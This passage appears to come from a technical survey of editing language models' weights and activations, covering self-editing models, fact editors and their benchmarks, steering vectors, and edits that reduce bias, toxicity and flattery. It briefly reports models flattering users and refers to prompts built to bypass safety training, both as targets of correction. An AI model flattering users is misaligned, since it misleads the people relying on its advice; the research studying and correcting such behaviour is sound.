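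In Kundu's replication, Claude Opus 5.5 raised MATH-500 accuracy from 6.7% to 58.1% by editing the output end of the model, without looking for an internal loop direction. It changed the scores of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the thinking. It also rescaled the final layer to make word choice more random, which helps a model break out of a repeated phrase. The rescaling alone brought accuracy to about 21%, an effect anyone could get by changing a sampling setting. Hu and colleagues ruled out such edits in advance.

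### Models that edit themselves

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, used one model as both editor and patient. Qwen3.5-27B received its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and 20 chances to run itself. In an early session, it compared its hidden states on answers that finished with those on answers that ran out of tokens. At layer 8 it found a direction $u$ between the two and weakened it by 5%:

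$$W' = W - 0.05\,uu^\top W$$

This edit is the same kind as Astra's but less than a hundredth as strong, and it raised accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%.

In later sessions, a separate program tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three of the first eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer and gained 6.6 points on 490 unseen problems. These layers keep a running summary of the text that gradually fades, and the time-step bias affects how fast. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another.

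The same model also repaired damage to a copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with large random numbers, which cut accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 163 in the others. The model capped the extreme values in the damaged matrix and, to be safe, in 19 others, which raised accuracy to 33.0%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%. This is a good example of diagnosis from weights alone, but a wrong rule is much harder to spot than a number a thousand times too large.

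Smaller models in the same family did badly. The 2B model made no edit, the 4B model withdrew its edits after they broke it, and the 9B model submitted one that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Yet in *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B made large gains by editing itself, because a program around the model discarded edits that did not help on practice questions. The best GSM8K score rose from 11.8% to 62.2%, and the best MATH-500 score from 7.0% to 32.2%. One edit more than tripled the MATH-500 score by changing only 16 numbers.

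The model's edits reflected little understanding of the weights. When the list of weights began with the first layer, 62% of its valid edits were to that layer, compared with 2.9% when the list was in random order. Its explanation for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from one of its own answers to a practice problem. With the same budget, random edits did as well on GSM8K but produced no improvement on MATH-500.

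### A rule rewritten, or an obstacle removed?

Nearly all the evidence on the Qwen3.5-0.8B edits suggests that they removed an obstacle to finishing answers. Ling and colleagues found that almost all the answers the edits corrected were ones the original model had not finished. The edits also help across subjects in a way that improved mathematics would not explain. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the edit designed for mathematics raised the SciBench score by 20.10 points, more than the edit designed for SciBench did. Kundu's attempt on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, failed, as Astra's had.

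Syed's analysis shows that the original model could already detect when it was done thinking, but its loops kept it from reaching that point. At the places in the text where the edited model stopped thinking and gave its answer, the original model gave stopping a probability above one half in 94% of cases.

With Astra's edit, the model finishes 67.8% of its answers, and 76.8% of those are right. With one of Syed's edits, it finishes 87.6%, and 52.2% of those are right. Syed suggests that Astra's edit may also improve the reasoning itself, but the problems it leaves unfinished are probably the harder ones, which would raise its score on the rest.

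Looping is arguably a rule too, since it is a regular behavior that appears on an open-ended range of inputs. In that sense, Astra's edit changed a rule and generalized well. But the edit only switched the model to something it could already do, and a nearly constant push is enough for that. It would not be enough for left-to-right arithmetic, where the edit has to change the answer by a different amount for each sum.

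### Writing a task into the weights

A better test is to ask for a task that the model does not perform on its own. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave four frontier models the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16 examples of a task. The tasks included giving a word's antonym, translating a word into French, doubling a number, and adding seven to a number. Given an input such as 12 and no instructions, the unedited Qwen model usually copies it. The frontier models had to edit the weights so that Qwen would answer 24 for the doubling task, or 19 for the adding task, without any examples in the prompt.

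Completed edits scored about as well as fine-tuning on the same 16 examples, which reached 86.5–88.2% depending on the method. GPT-6 Astra averaged 92.6%. The editors had an advantage, though, because they knew these tasks and often added their own examples.

The most common strategy was to store a task vector, a relative of the function vectors from Todd and colleagues, behind a condition. In these models, each MLP neuron has two vectors that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it. The editor takes a little-used neuron and sets both reading vectors to $\alpha k$, where $k$ detects the prompt's format. It sets the writing vector so that the neuron's output for residual stream $x$ is

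$$\frac{\mathrm{silu}(\alpha\,k\cdot x)}{\mathrm{silu}(\alpha)}\,(k\cdot x)\,v$$

where silu is the model's smooth on-off function and $v$ is the task vector. When the format matches, $k\cdot x$ is about 1 and the neuron adds $v$. In ordinary text $k\cdot x$ is about 0 and it adds nothing.

This is an explicit conditional, but its condition is too crude. Of 23 working edits of this kind, only 4 had neurons that responded at least twice as strongly to their own task as to other tasks in the same format. When the researchers posed the same problems as questions, the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.1's edits fell to 13%, while examples in the prompt still gave 89%. Since $v$ is fixed, the rest of the model has to produce the individual answers, as it does with function vectors.

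In one test, Gemini 4 Argon received a description of each task and a list of inputs without answers. For the two arithmetic tasks, doubling and adding seven, it wrote circuits that work digit by digit and gave the right answer for every unseen number. Antonyms, capitals and French have no such rule, so it stored the listed items one at a time and got 0–17% of unlisted items right.

These edits also do not seem to reuse the method the model applies when it sees examples in the prompt. In Llama 3.2 1B, the arithmetic edits scored 100%, while examples in the prompt gave 83.4% and 80.6%. The edits and the examples moved the residual stream in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.01 or less. This is fairly strong evidence that an editor can write a new computation into a language model, not just select an existing one.

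But each digit circuit from the test without answers changed 9.7 million weights and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The circuit for doubling raised perplexity on such text from 17.3 to 33.9, and the one for adding seven raised it to 752,686, which means the model could no longer write at all. When Gemini worked from only 16 inputs, the damage was much smaller, with perplexities of 19.0 and 22.9, and accuracy was almost the same. Neither task required overriding a rule that the model already followed in that format, as changing the order of operations would.

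### A conditional rule built by hand

The most precise example of a rule written from the weights came from a person. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied a 12-layer model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, using only its weights and activations, with no fitting or training. Oskin's simplest edit puts a new association into one spare neuron. It moved the intended next token from 578th to first in the model's ranking and raised the model's loss on other text by only 0.25%.

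Such an edit depends only on what the neuron reads at its own position. To make it depend on earlier text, Oskin installed a circuit with two parts:

1. An attention head marks the fact that a chosen token has occurred, by writing a signal into the residual stream.
2. A neuron two layers higher reads the signal and, when it is there, adds a vector that changes the prediction.

The edit therefore makes the model favour a particular token at the current position only if another chosen token appeared earlier in the context.

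The design relies on unused room in the residual stream. This model uses only about a quarter of the stream's dimensions, so a random direction can carry a signal between two new components without affecting the rest of the model. The neuron has to stay off when the signal is absent, which took extra work because the model has no bias terms to set a threshold. The layer where a vector is added also affects how much of its direction remains when the model makes its prediction. A vector added before the second layer keeps only a tenth, while one added in the last third of the layers can keep up to 80%.

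Copying activations from one sentence into another, as described in an earlier section, supplied the trigger for a rule the model had already learned, whereas Oskin built both the trigger and the response. Oskin also connected a new component to a neuron the model had learned in training, and controlled that neuron from two layers below, with 86% of the effect passing through it. A hand-built trigger can therefore control a learned neuron as well as produce a fixed output.

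Left-to-right arithmetic needs this type of condition. A head like Oskin's could mark whether a plus sign came before the times sign, which distinguishes 2+3\*3 from 3\*3+2. Producing the right response is harder, because Oskin's circuit favours one token chosen in advance, while an arithmetic edit would have to make the model add 2 and 3 first and pass the result on to the multiplication.

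## What else changes, and does the edit last?

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from short tests run soon after an edit. They don't show whether the model would behave the same way in ordinary use, what else the edit damaged, or whether later training would undo it. Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from edited facts, but much of it applies to rules too.

### Answers the model writes by itself

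Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested fact editors by letting the edited model answer questions normally. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three well-known question sets, and the editors had to correct answers that a model had got wrong. The usual tests of editing are easier than this in four ways:

- They repeat the editing prompt exactly, with no instructions around it.
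- They use teacher forcing, which means that the test supplies the correct earlier words of the answer before asking for the next one, even if the model would have got them wrong.
- They cut the model's answer off at the length of the right answer.
- They give partial credit for each matching token.

In the realistic version, the prompt includes instructions, the model continues from its own words until it ends the answer itself, and another language model grades the whole answer. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on QAEdit, in percent. For the last column, the researchers edited a subset of 1,000 questions into the model one after another.

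| Editor | Usual test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

WISE and GRACE both keep edits in an added memory. GRACE needs a close match to the edited input, so adding an instruction to the prompt cut its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing.

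Much of the drop in scores comes from what the model writes after the right answer. When Llama 3 8B's own output determined where the text ended, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% and fine-tuning's from 100% to 20.2%. In one case, an edited model correctly wrote "April 1st" and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

The same thing could happen with a rule. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues counted their operator swap as a success once the left-to-right answer became the most likely next token. A model that answered 2 + 3\*3 with "15, because 3\*3 is 9 and 2 more makes 11" would therefore have counted as a success.

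### When the old answer returns

An edit can also work when the model is asked the plain question but fail when other text comes before it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. They put one of three texts before the editing prompt and checked whether the edited model went back to the old answer. The texts were a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated many times, and a question such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

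After the Wikipedia summary, Llama 3 8B gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases edited with AlphaEdit, 70.3% with PMET (a relative of MEMIT), 55.0% with ROME, and 52.8% with MEMIT. The question brought the old answer back less often, in 35–39% of cases across the four editors. All four had scored at least 94% on the usual test of edit success.

Xie and colleagues included a prompt in their test set only if it had already caused an edit made by ROME, MEMIT or MEND (another editor) to revert, so their results don't estimate how often edits fail in ordinary use.

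All three texts also contain the old answer, so the model may simply be copying it from the prompt. The researchers traced the effect to certain attention heads in later layers. Switching these off in a model edited with ROME lowered the probability of the old answer from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the probability of the new answer only from 16.5% to 20.7%. Heads that copy from the prompt and heads that retrieve a stored fact could both produce this result. Naming a third answer in the text could help distinguish them. If the model gave that answer just as readily, copying would be the more likely explanation.

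For left-to-right arithmetic, the matching test puts ordinary text containing the number 11 before "2+3\*3=". A prompt that says "multiplication comes first" would not test the same thing, because a well-edited model should arguably follow it and answer 11.

### Damage from many edits

Gu, Xu and colleagues found in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) that repeated edits with popular methods lowered performance on unrelated tasks, in some cases almost to zero. To reduce this damage, they restricted each edit to the weights that it changed most relative to their original values.

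The QAEdit experiments showed the same problem in the newer editors. After 1,000 edits in a row, three models edited by fine-tuning still answered an average of 40.5% of the edited questions correctly. The other five editors averaged less than 3%. ROME and MEMIT also ruined the models, which then scored at most 2.8% on questions unrelated to the edits. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but almost none of its edits worked.

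Each ROME edit causes a small shift in inputs with similar keys, and these shifts can add up over many edits. The total of 1,000 shifts would be about 32 times as large as a single shift if they pointed in random directions, and 1,000 times as large if they all pointed the same way.

Some of the damage comes from making the edits one at a time. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, point out that editing studies usually train on one fact until the model has learned it and then move on, so later edits overwrite earlier ones. They instead went through all the facts repeatedly, as in normal training. With 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, this raised the fine-tuning method's success rate from 75.3% to 99.7%, and its score on paraphrases from 67.2% to 91.8%. The model's score on general tasks rose from 28.3 to 39.3, still well below the 57.4 of a model whose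 editing method had changed almost nothing. Training on several facts at once removed much of the remaining damage. When they also chose a better layer to edit, the method sustained 100,000 edits without loss of general ability.

Anyone who wants to install a rule through examples should train the model on all the examples together. Teaching it each of the 729 sums of the form $a+b*c$ with one-digit numbers separately would take nearly as many edits as the number that ruined the models in QAEdit.

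### Measuring damage in a model with known contents

Nobody has a full list of what a large language model has learned, so tests for damage from an edit can check only a sample. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) avoided this problem by training small, 31-million-parameter models entirely on artificial facts. The simplest model was trained on six relations for each of 120,000 subjects and got 95% of them right.

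Changing one fact was easy and did little harm. But one experiment, which was closer to editing a rule, trained the model to give the same answer for one relation whatever the subject. Examples covering 5% of the subjects were enough for the model to do this for nearly all the others. However, its accuracy on everything else fell to between 70% and 80%. This is surprising, since the model could have learned to give that answer whenever the relation came up and left its stored facts alone.

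These models had little spare capacity because the researchers had chosen the number of facts to match what a model of this size could learn. A large language model may have more room for a new rule, so adding one could do less damage than it did in this experiment.

The edits also failed to update some related facts. In a second model, two relations always had matching values. ROME changed the first in every trial, but the second changed to match in only 90% of them. In a third model, some facts implied others, as an employer's location might imply an employee's city. Editing a fact almost never changed the one it implied.

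When Iofinova and Alistarh used full fine-tuning to erase one of the two matching relations, the other stayed almost intact, so the erased information could still be recovered from it. An arithmetic edit could fail in the same way if the model completed "2+3\*3=" with 15 but still labeled "2+3\*3 equals 11" as true.

### Why unrelated questions miss broken rules

Many studies measure locality with questions unrelated to the edit. In one QAEdit example, the edit corrects the model's answer about whom Grete Stern married, and the locality question is when a clock tower in London was built. Such questions can detect a ruined model, but they are a poor test of locality when the edit changes a rule.

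According to the learning-rate calculation in the first section, an edit lowers another input's margin in proportion to the product of the two inputs' gradients. If the edit is made on 2+3\*3, that product should be near zero for a question about a clock tower, but it could be large for 3\*3+2, which involves the same digits, operators and arithmetic neurons. An edit is therefore least likely to harm unrelated questions.

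Averaging hides the problem further. If five of the 1,000 questions in a locality set are sums, an edit that breaks all five and nothing else still scores 99.5%. In a small example of such selective damage, Wang and colleagues' edit to the geometric mean spoiled the formula for the arithmetic mean but not the one for the area of a circle.

Locality scores also count only answers that have changed. If an edit reduces the margin for 3\*3+2 from 5 to 0.5, the most likely answer is still 11, so the test records no damage. But the next edit could change the answer, and a model that samples its words at random would already get it wrong fairly often. An editor could catch this by comparing margins as well as answers before and after the edit.

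### Does locating a behaviour show where to edit it?

ROME and MEMIT edit the layers where causal tracing finds the largest effect on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether this works for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J got right, edited each one at nine layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at that layer.

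Layer choice alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13).

ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there wasn't much variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for fine-tuning, for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and for tasks such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these tasks and editors, it never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in success. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what others contribute.

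Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same for a broader behaviour, answering truthfully. Earlier work had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, and had made the model more truthful by adding a fixed vector at each. The same kind of edit at 16 random heads did much less, which suggested that the choice of heads mattered. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the selected ones. Both matched an edit trained across all the heads. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five were each enough alone, and none of these had stood out in the probing.

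A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited part normally produces the behaviour. This applies to several experiments in earlier sections, including the operator swap in layer 0.

In the main reply, *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that it matters how one locates the parts to edit. Causal tracing looks for parts that affect the final answer, which may include parts that only put the answer into words. Guo and Syed's team instead looked for the layers that retrieve the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these were the layers where a probe's ability to identify the sport rose fastest. They fine-tuned the same number of weights in each version and averaged the results over three models.

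The edits differed most when the questions changed format. On multiple-choice questions, editing the retrieval layers beat editing other locations by more than 40 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the old answers for half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the old answers in models edited at locations chosen by causal tracing, but only about 20% in models edited at the retrieval layers. But when the edit covered every athlete in a sport at once, most locations did about equally well.

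These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. An edit's location may have little effect on whether the edit succeeds, but still affect how widely it applies and how long it lasts. Yang, Tang and colleagues' search over layers supports this for fine-tuning. Training nearly any part of any layer gave almost perfect edit success. Edits to early layers carried over best to paraphrases, while edits to later layers did less harm to general ability.

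These results concern facts or truthfulness, and it may be harder to locate rules in a way that helps with editing them. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on tasks that included arithmetic, while trying to preserve the models' general science knowledge. In one version they trained only the 800 components in the task's circuit, and in another they trained only 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. On arithmetic, both versions did better than training every component, but training the circuit was not substantially better than training the random components.

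The researchers attribute this to the circuit moving during training. Attention components, which they associate with skills, changed much more than MLP components, which they associate with knowledge. Training the circuit found after an earlier fine-tuning run worked much better, but an editor would have to train the model once just to find that circuit.

The evidence that facts are different is weak. Training the circuit removed 73.6% of the targeted biology facts, compared with 71.6% for training random components. For the ability to continue a repeated pattern, the forgetting rates were 95.5% and 95.2%. The arithmetic result is more convincing, and it agrees with Prakash and colleagues' repairs to mathematical reasoning, where restricting the change to a circuit made almost no difference.

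Tracing can still help in choosing what an edit should cover. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* studies models that fill in hidden words in any order. Tracing showed that their first attention layer mixes the wording of a question into the position of the name. The paper's editing method therefore fits each edit to many versions of the statement with different words hidden, including reversed ones. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in one model and from 20.3% to 83.6% in another. On QAEdit, however, only 32.5% and 44.6% of the two models' wrong answers became at least partly right.

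It seems best to treat the location of a rule edit as one more setting to test, with random locations of the same size as a control. *HypoLoop* (2026) describes a similar method, which can choose new parts of the model in each round based on the remaining errors.

### How reliable are steering vectors?

Activation edits don't accumulate damage in the weights, but their effect varies from one input to the next. Tan, Chanin and colleagues measured this variation in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), using two chat models and about 40 sets of two-choice questions about topics such as personality and opinions. They recorded how steeply the model's preference for the intended answer rose as they increased the strength of a steering vector.

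If $m(x)$ is now the score of the intended answer minus that of the other, $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the vector and $\lambda$ is its strength, then to first order

$$m_\lambda(x) \approx m(x) + \lambda\, v\cdot\nabla_h m(x)$$

The vector is the same for every input, but the gradient varies, so the effect can be large, small or negative. Tan and colleagues found all three, and for some behaviours the vector pushed close to half of the inputs the wrong way. An average can hide the negative effects. If the slope is +3 for 60% of inputs and −1 for the rest, the average is +1.4.

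Some of the variation came from irrelevant features, such as whether the intended answer was labelled A or B. The vectors often still worked on new prompts, but for several behaviours a reasonable change to the prompt made them fail.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning as ways to make Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. A judge scored each answer for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and a zero on any of these made the total zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Steering vectors made from average differences in activations did much worse, as did those from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into interpretable parts.

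Training the intervention has since closed part of the gap. Wang and Veitch's comparison shows how much room there was. The simple method adds a fixed vector $\alpha W\theta$ to the residual stream, where $\theta$ holds the average differences at the heads and $W$ is the matrix that writes their outputs. Their trained version adds

$$(a\cdot o)\,Wb$$

where $o$ is the output of the layer's heads and training sets both $a$ and $b$. The strength $a\cdot o$ now depends on the input. This edit was far better at making answers truthful while keeping them informative, although the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a variable strength from that of training. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), a group that included some of AxBench's researchers trained vectors on pairs of better and worse answers. These beat earlier steering methods on AxBench and came much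 closer to prompting. They also held up against prompts designed to bypass them, which defeated instructions given in the prompt.

Bringing a concept into an answer is easier than following a new rule, so these gains may not carry over to rule edits. Rule edits should still be compared with prompting. If telling a model to work from left to right succeeds on more sums than a steering vector does, the vector is worth using only if it has some other advantage.

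### A test battery for a rule edit

These findings suggest six tests for an edit that makes a model work from left to right:

| Test | Prompt | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen instances | 6+2\*7 | 56 |
| Other wordings | six plus two times seven | 56 |
| | Does 6+2\*7 equal 20? | No |
| Boundary cases | 6+(2\*7) | 20 |
| | 2\*7+6 | 20 |
| | Six coins and two piles of seven coins | 20 |
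| Sibling rules | 10−4−3 | 3 |
| | In Python: True or False and False | True |
| Long generation | Work out 6+2\*7, showing each step | 8, then 56, with no return to 20 |
| Later fine-tuning | 6+2\*7, after further training | 56 |

The Python prompt tests a similar rule in another setting. Python applies "and" before "or", so the answer is True, but a model that now reads everything from left to right would output False.

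Each test needs many prompts and free-form answers. It should also compare the edited model with the unedited model, the unedited model told to work from left to right, and a model given an edit of the same size at a random location. Researchers should report both the average effect and how many sums the edit moved in the wrong direction.

Tests of published rule edits have mostly covered unseen instances and other wordings. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues reported none of the six tests for the operator swap. Lei and colleagues tested logic edits on unseen problems and on other reasoning patterns, the most thorough test of sibling rules. Wang and colleagues tested new wordings and new numbers, though at least one pair of numbers gave the same answer as before. Zhou and colleagues tested cases that follow from an edited law or medical rule. Skianis and Likas tested unseen inputs and rephrased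 the problems as questions, which exposed a serious weakness. Long generation has been properly tested mainly in the edits that stop Qwen from looping, which were meant for long answers.

No one has systematically tested boundary cases, and none of these studies appears to have checked whether a rule survives later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues' retraining comes closest, but it was a deliberate attempt to bring back old facts.

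The outcome would probably depend on the training data. Text without sums shares little with the edited rule, so by the gradient argument it should change the rule little. Ordinary mathematics problems would train the model directly towards the answer 20. A fair test would use one training set of each kind. A steering vector isn't stored in the weights, but it needs the same test. If circuits move during training, a vector fitted to the old model may no longer work in the new one.

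## Can such edits correct unwanted behaviour?

Stopping a model from flattering its users is much like changing its order of operations. Flattery can appear on an open-ended set of inputs and no single wording triggers it, so correcting one answer isn't enough. But flattery is harder to define, because people disagree about when praise becomes flattery, while anyone can work out what left-to-right arithmetic gives for 4+5\*2. The edited model should still praise a good business plan and stop praising a hopeless one, and many plans are somewhere in between.

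A lower score on a test of flattery could mean that the edit removed the behaviour, made it rarer, or only hid it, so that other prompts, steering the activations or further training would bring it back. The edits that targeted Qwen's looping made it rarer, since a third of the answers to one test still reached the length limit after Astra's edit. Looping was unusually easy to measure, because it is clear whether an answer finished.

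### Removing a cue that a classifier should ignore

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, corrected a classifier that relied on gender. They built it on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so nothing in the labels showed that gender was the wrong cue. Before the correction, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time on a balanced set of biographies, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

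Their method, SHIFT, uses sparse autoencoders, the networks that split activations into interpretable parts. An autoencoder approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i$$

where $b$ is a constant, each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $v_i$, and most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ are zero for any one input. The correction then goes like this:

1. Use gradients to estimate which features the classifier's accuracy depends on. There were 67.
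2. Have a person look at the text that activates each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the strengths of the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, continue training on the original biased data.

These are the results on the balanced set, in percent. The worst group is the one the classifier did worst on, out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

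| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Random guessing would match gender 50% of the time, so the edit removed almost all of the model's reliance on gender. The reliance did not return after further training on data in which gender still predicted every label, presumably because the features that carried gender stayed off.

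The task was about as favourable as it could be, because a person can easily recognise gender as a cue and the classifier had no other abilities to damage. The autoencoders did not capture 1–15% of the variation in the activations, so another cue could go unnoticed there.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) applies a similar idea to a medical text classifier by blocking features during fine-tuning. Blocking features related to artefacts in the records improved the predictions, but blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The improvement therefore came from the choice of features, not just from using fewer.

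### Making toxic text rarer

Toxicity can't be defined by a short checklist of features. In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) instead looked for one direction that separates toxic from harmless text and built it into the weights. (This is not the Wang group that edited formulas.) Their probe, trained on LLaMA-2-7B's activations, classified about 90% of test comments correctly.

Each neuron in this model has a gate, a vector $g_i$ whose product with the input $x$ determines how active the neuron is. If $w$ is the probe's direction for toxic text, the edit finds the gates that point most nearly away from $w$ and changes them to

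$$g_i' = g_i + \alpha w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_i'\cdot x = g_i\cdot x + \alpha\,w\cdot x$$

These neurons are normally inactive in toxic text. After the edit, toxic text makes $w\cdot x$ large and activates them, which should move the output away from toxicity. On mathematics problems, $w\cdot x$ is close to zero, so little changes. The edit's effect therefore depends on the input, unlike that of a fixed steering vector. The edit covers 16,384 neurons, whose gates hold about 1% of the model's weights.

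The table compares it with other methods. Toxicity and ability are in percent, and ability is the average score on four tests, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

| Method | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| LoRA | 86.7 | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 68.7 | 8.5 | 35.6 |
| Task vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
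| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |
| Model Surgery, random neurons | 74.5 | 15.0 | 34.7 |

DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It reduced toxicity almost as much as Model Surgery on RealToxicityPrompts, but much less than Model Surgery on ToxiGen. The model lost slightly less ability with DPO than with Model Surgery. LoRA did badly partly because its training data labelled some toxic comments as harmless. The Model Surgery edit took half an hour on one chip, compared with 6.9 hours for each of the three training methods.

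The last row shows that the choice of neurons mattered much more on ToxiGen than on RealToxicityPrompts. Adding $w$ to random neurons achieved nearly 80% of the reduction on RealToxicityPrompts but only about 12% of it on ToxiGen. A researcher who had used only RealToxicityPrompts might have concluded that almost any neurons would work.

Model Surgery made toxic text less common but did not eliminate it. It was less effective in the one large model tested, LLaMA-2-70B, where the ToxiGen score fell only from 84.2% to 67.7%, although the other toxicity score fell from 43.5% to 11.8%. The model's ability fell by 1.2 points. In the chat version of the 7B model, a similar edit raised the refusal rate from 64.6% to 77.4% on prompts designed to bypass its safety training.

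### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

The task vector in the table is a simple form of weight arithmetic. Researchers fine-tune a copy of the model, subtract the original weights from the copy's weights, and add a multiple of the difference back to the original. The difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including the style and subject matter of the examples, which may be why this method reduced the model's ability by 4.4 points.

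Fierro and Roger (2025) proposed using two fine-tunes that teach opposite behaviours. Suppose one changes the weights by $s+b$ and the other by $s-b$, where $s$ is what the two sets of examples share and $b$ is the behaviour. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $2b$, so the corrected weights are

$$\theta' = \theta + k\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

where $\theta$ holds the original weights, $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$ hold those of the two copies, and $k$ sets the strength. The refusal edit *C-ΔΘ* also subtracts opposite copies, but within a circuit. The cancellation is only as good as the match between the two sets of examples. If the honest answers are also shorter than the flattering ones, then $b$ contains a preference for short answers, and the edit will install that too. Since Wang and colleagues tested only the one-sided version, their figures don't show how much the second fine-tune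 helps.

### Editing one ethical choice

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies fact editors to moral choices, treating a situation as the subject and the model's action as the object. In one example, a student discusses who did what in a group project, and the edit sets whether the student shares the credit. ROME and a form of fine-tuning reliably changed the choice in the edited situation.

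A single edit also shifted the model's accuracy on other moral questions. An editor trying to make the model kinder in general would count this as generality, while one who only wanted to fix its advice on group projects would count it as a failure of locality. In one of the benchmark's harder dilemmas, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a dying patient who can't speak. The answer key counts refusal as the good action, which many people would dispute.

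The accuracy figures also need a check that the model hasn't become more likely to give one verdict whatever the question. The questions are balanced, so a model that called every action wrong would score 50%. A fall from 80% to 50% could therefore mean that the model's moral judgement had got worse, or only that it was giving the same answer every time. A rise in accuracy would be harder to explain that way.

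Huang and colleagues found almost no change in Llama 3 8B's general abilities after one edit. Its score on a reading test, for example, fell from 62.2% to between 61.0% and 61.8%. But they report that the unedited model scored 99.6% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, when it had to answer with only a number. That is far above what models of this size normally score, so the scoring was probably too lenient to detect damage to its mathematics.

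### Flattery as a direction

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, steering vectors for character traits such as flattery. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. The model writes answers with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, as with Astra's loop direction. Subtracting it while the model runs should suppress the trait.

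Reducing flattery doesn't necessarily improve advice, though. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), steering a model against its flattery vector increased warranted pushback only from 16% to 20%. A vector built from examples of constructive criticism increased it to 39%, but unwarranted pushback also rose, from 1% to 5%. The flattery vector evidently contains little about what a good adviser would say instead. It is also fixed, so it pushes in the same direction whether the user's plan is good or bad.

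The second use of persona vectors is preventative steering. When fine-tuning on some data would give the model an unwanted trait, this method adds the vector for that trait during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose that fitting the data requires moving the activations a distance $d$ along the trait direction. If steering supplies a distance $c$, the weights only have to learn the remaining $d-c$, and only that shift remains when steering stops.

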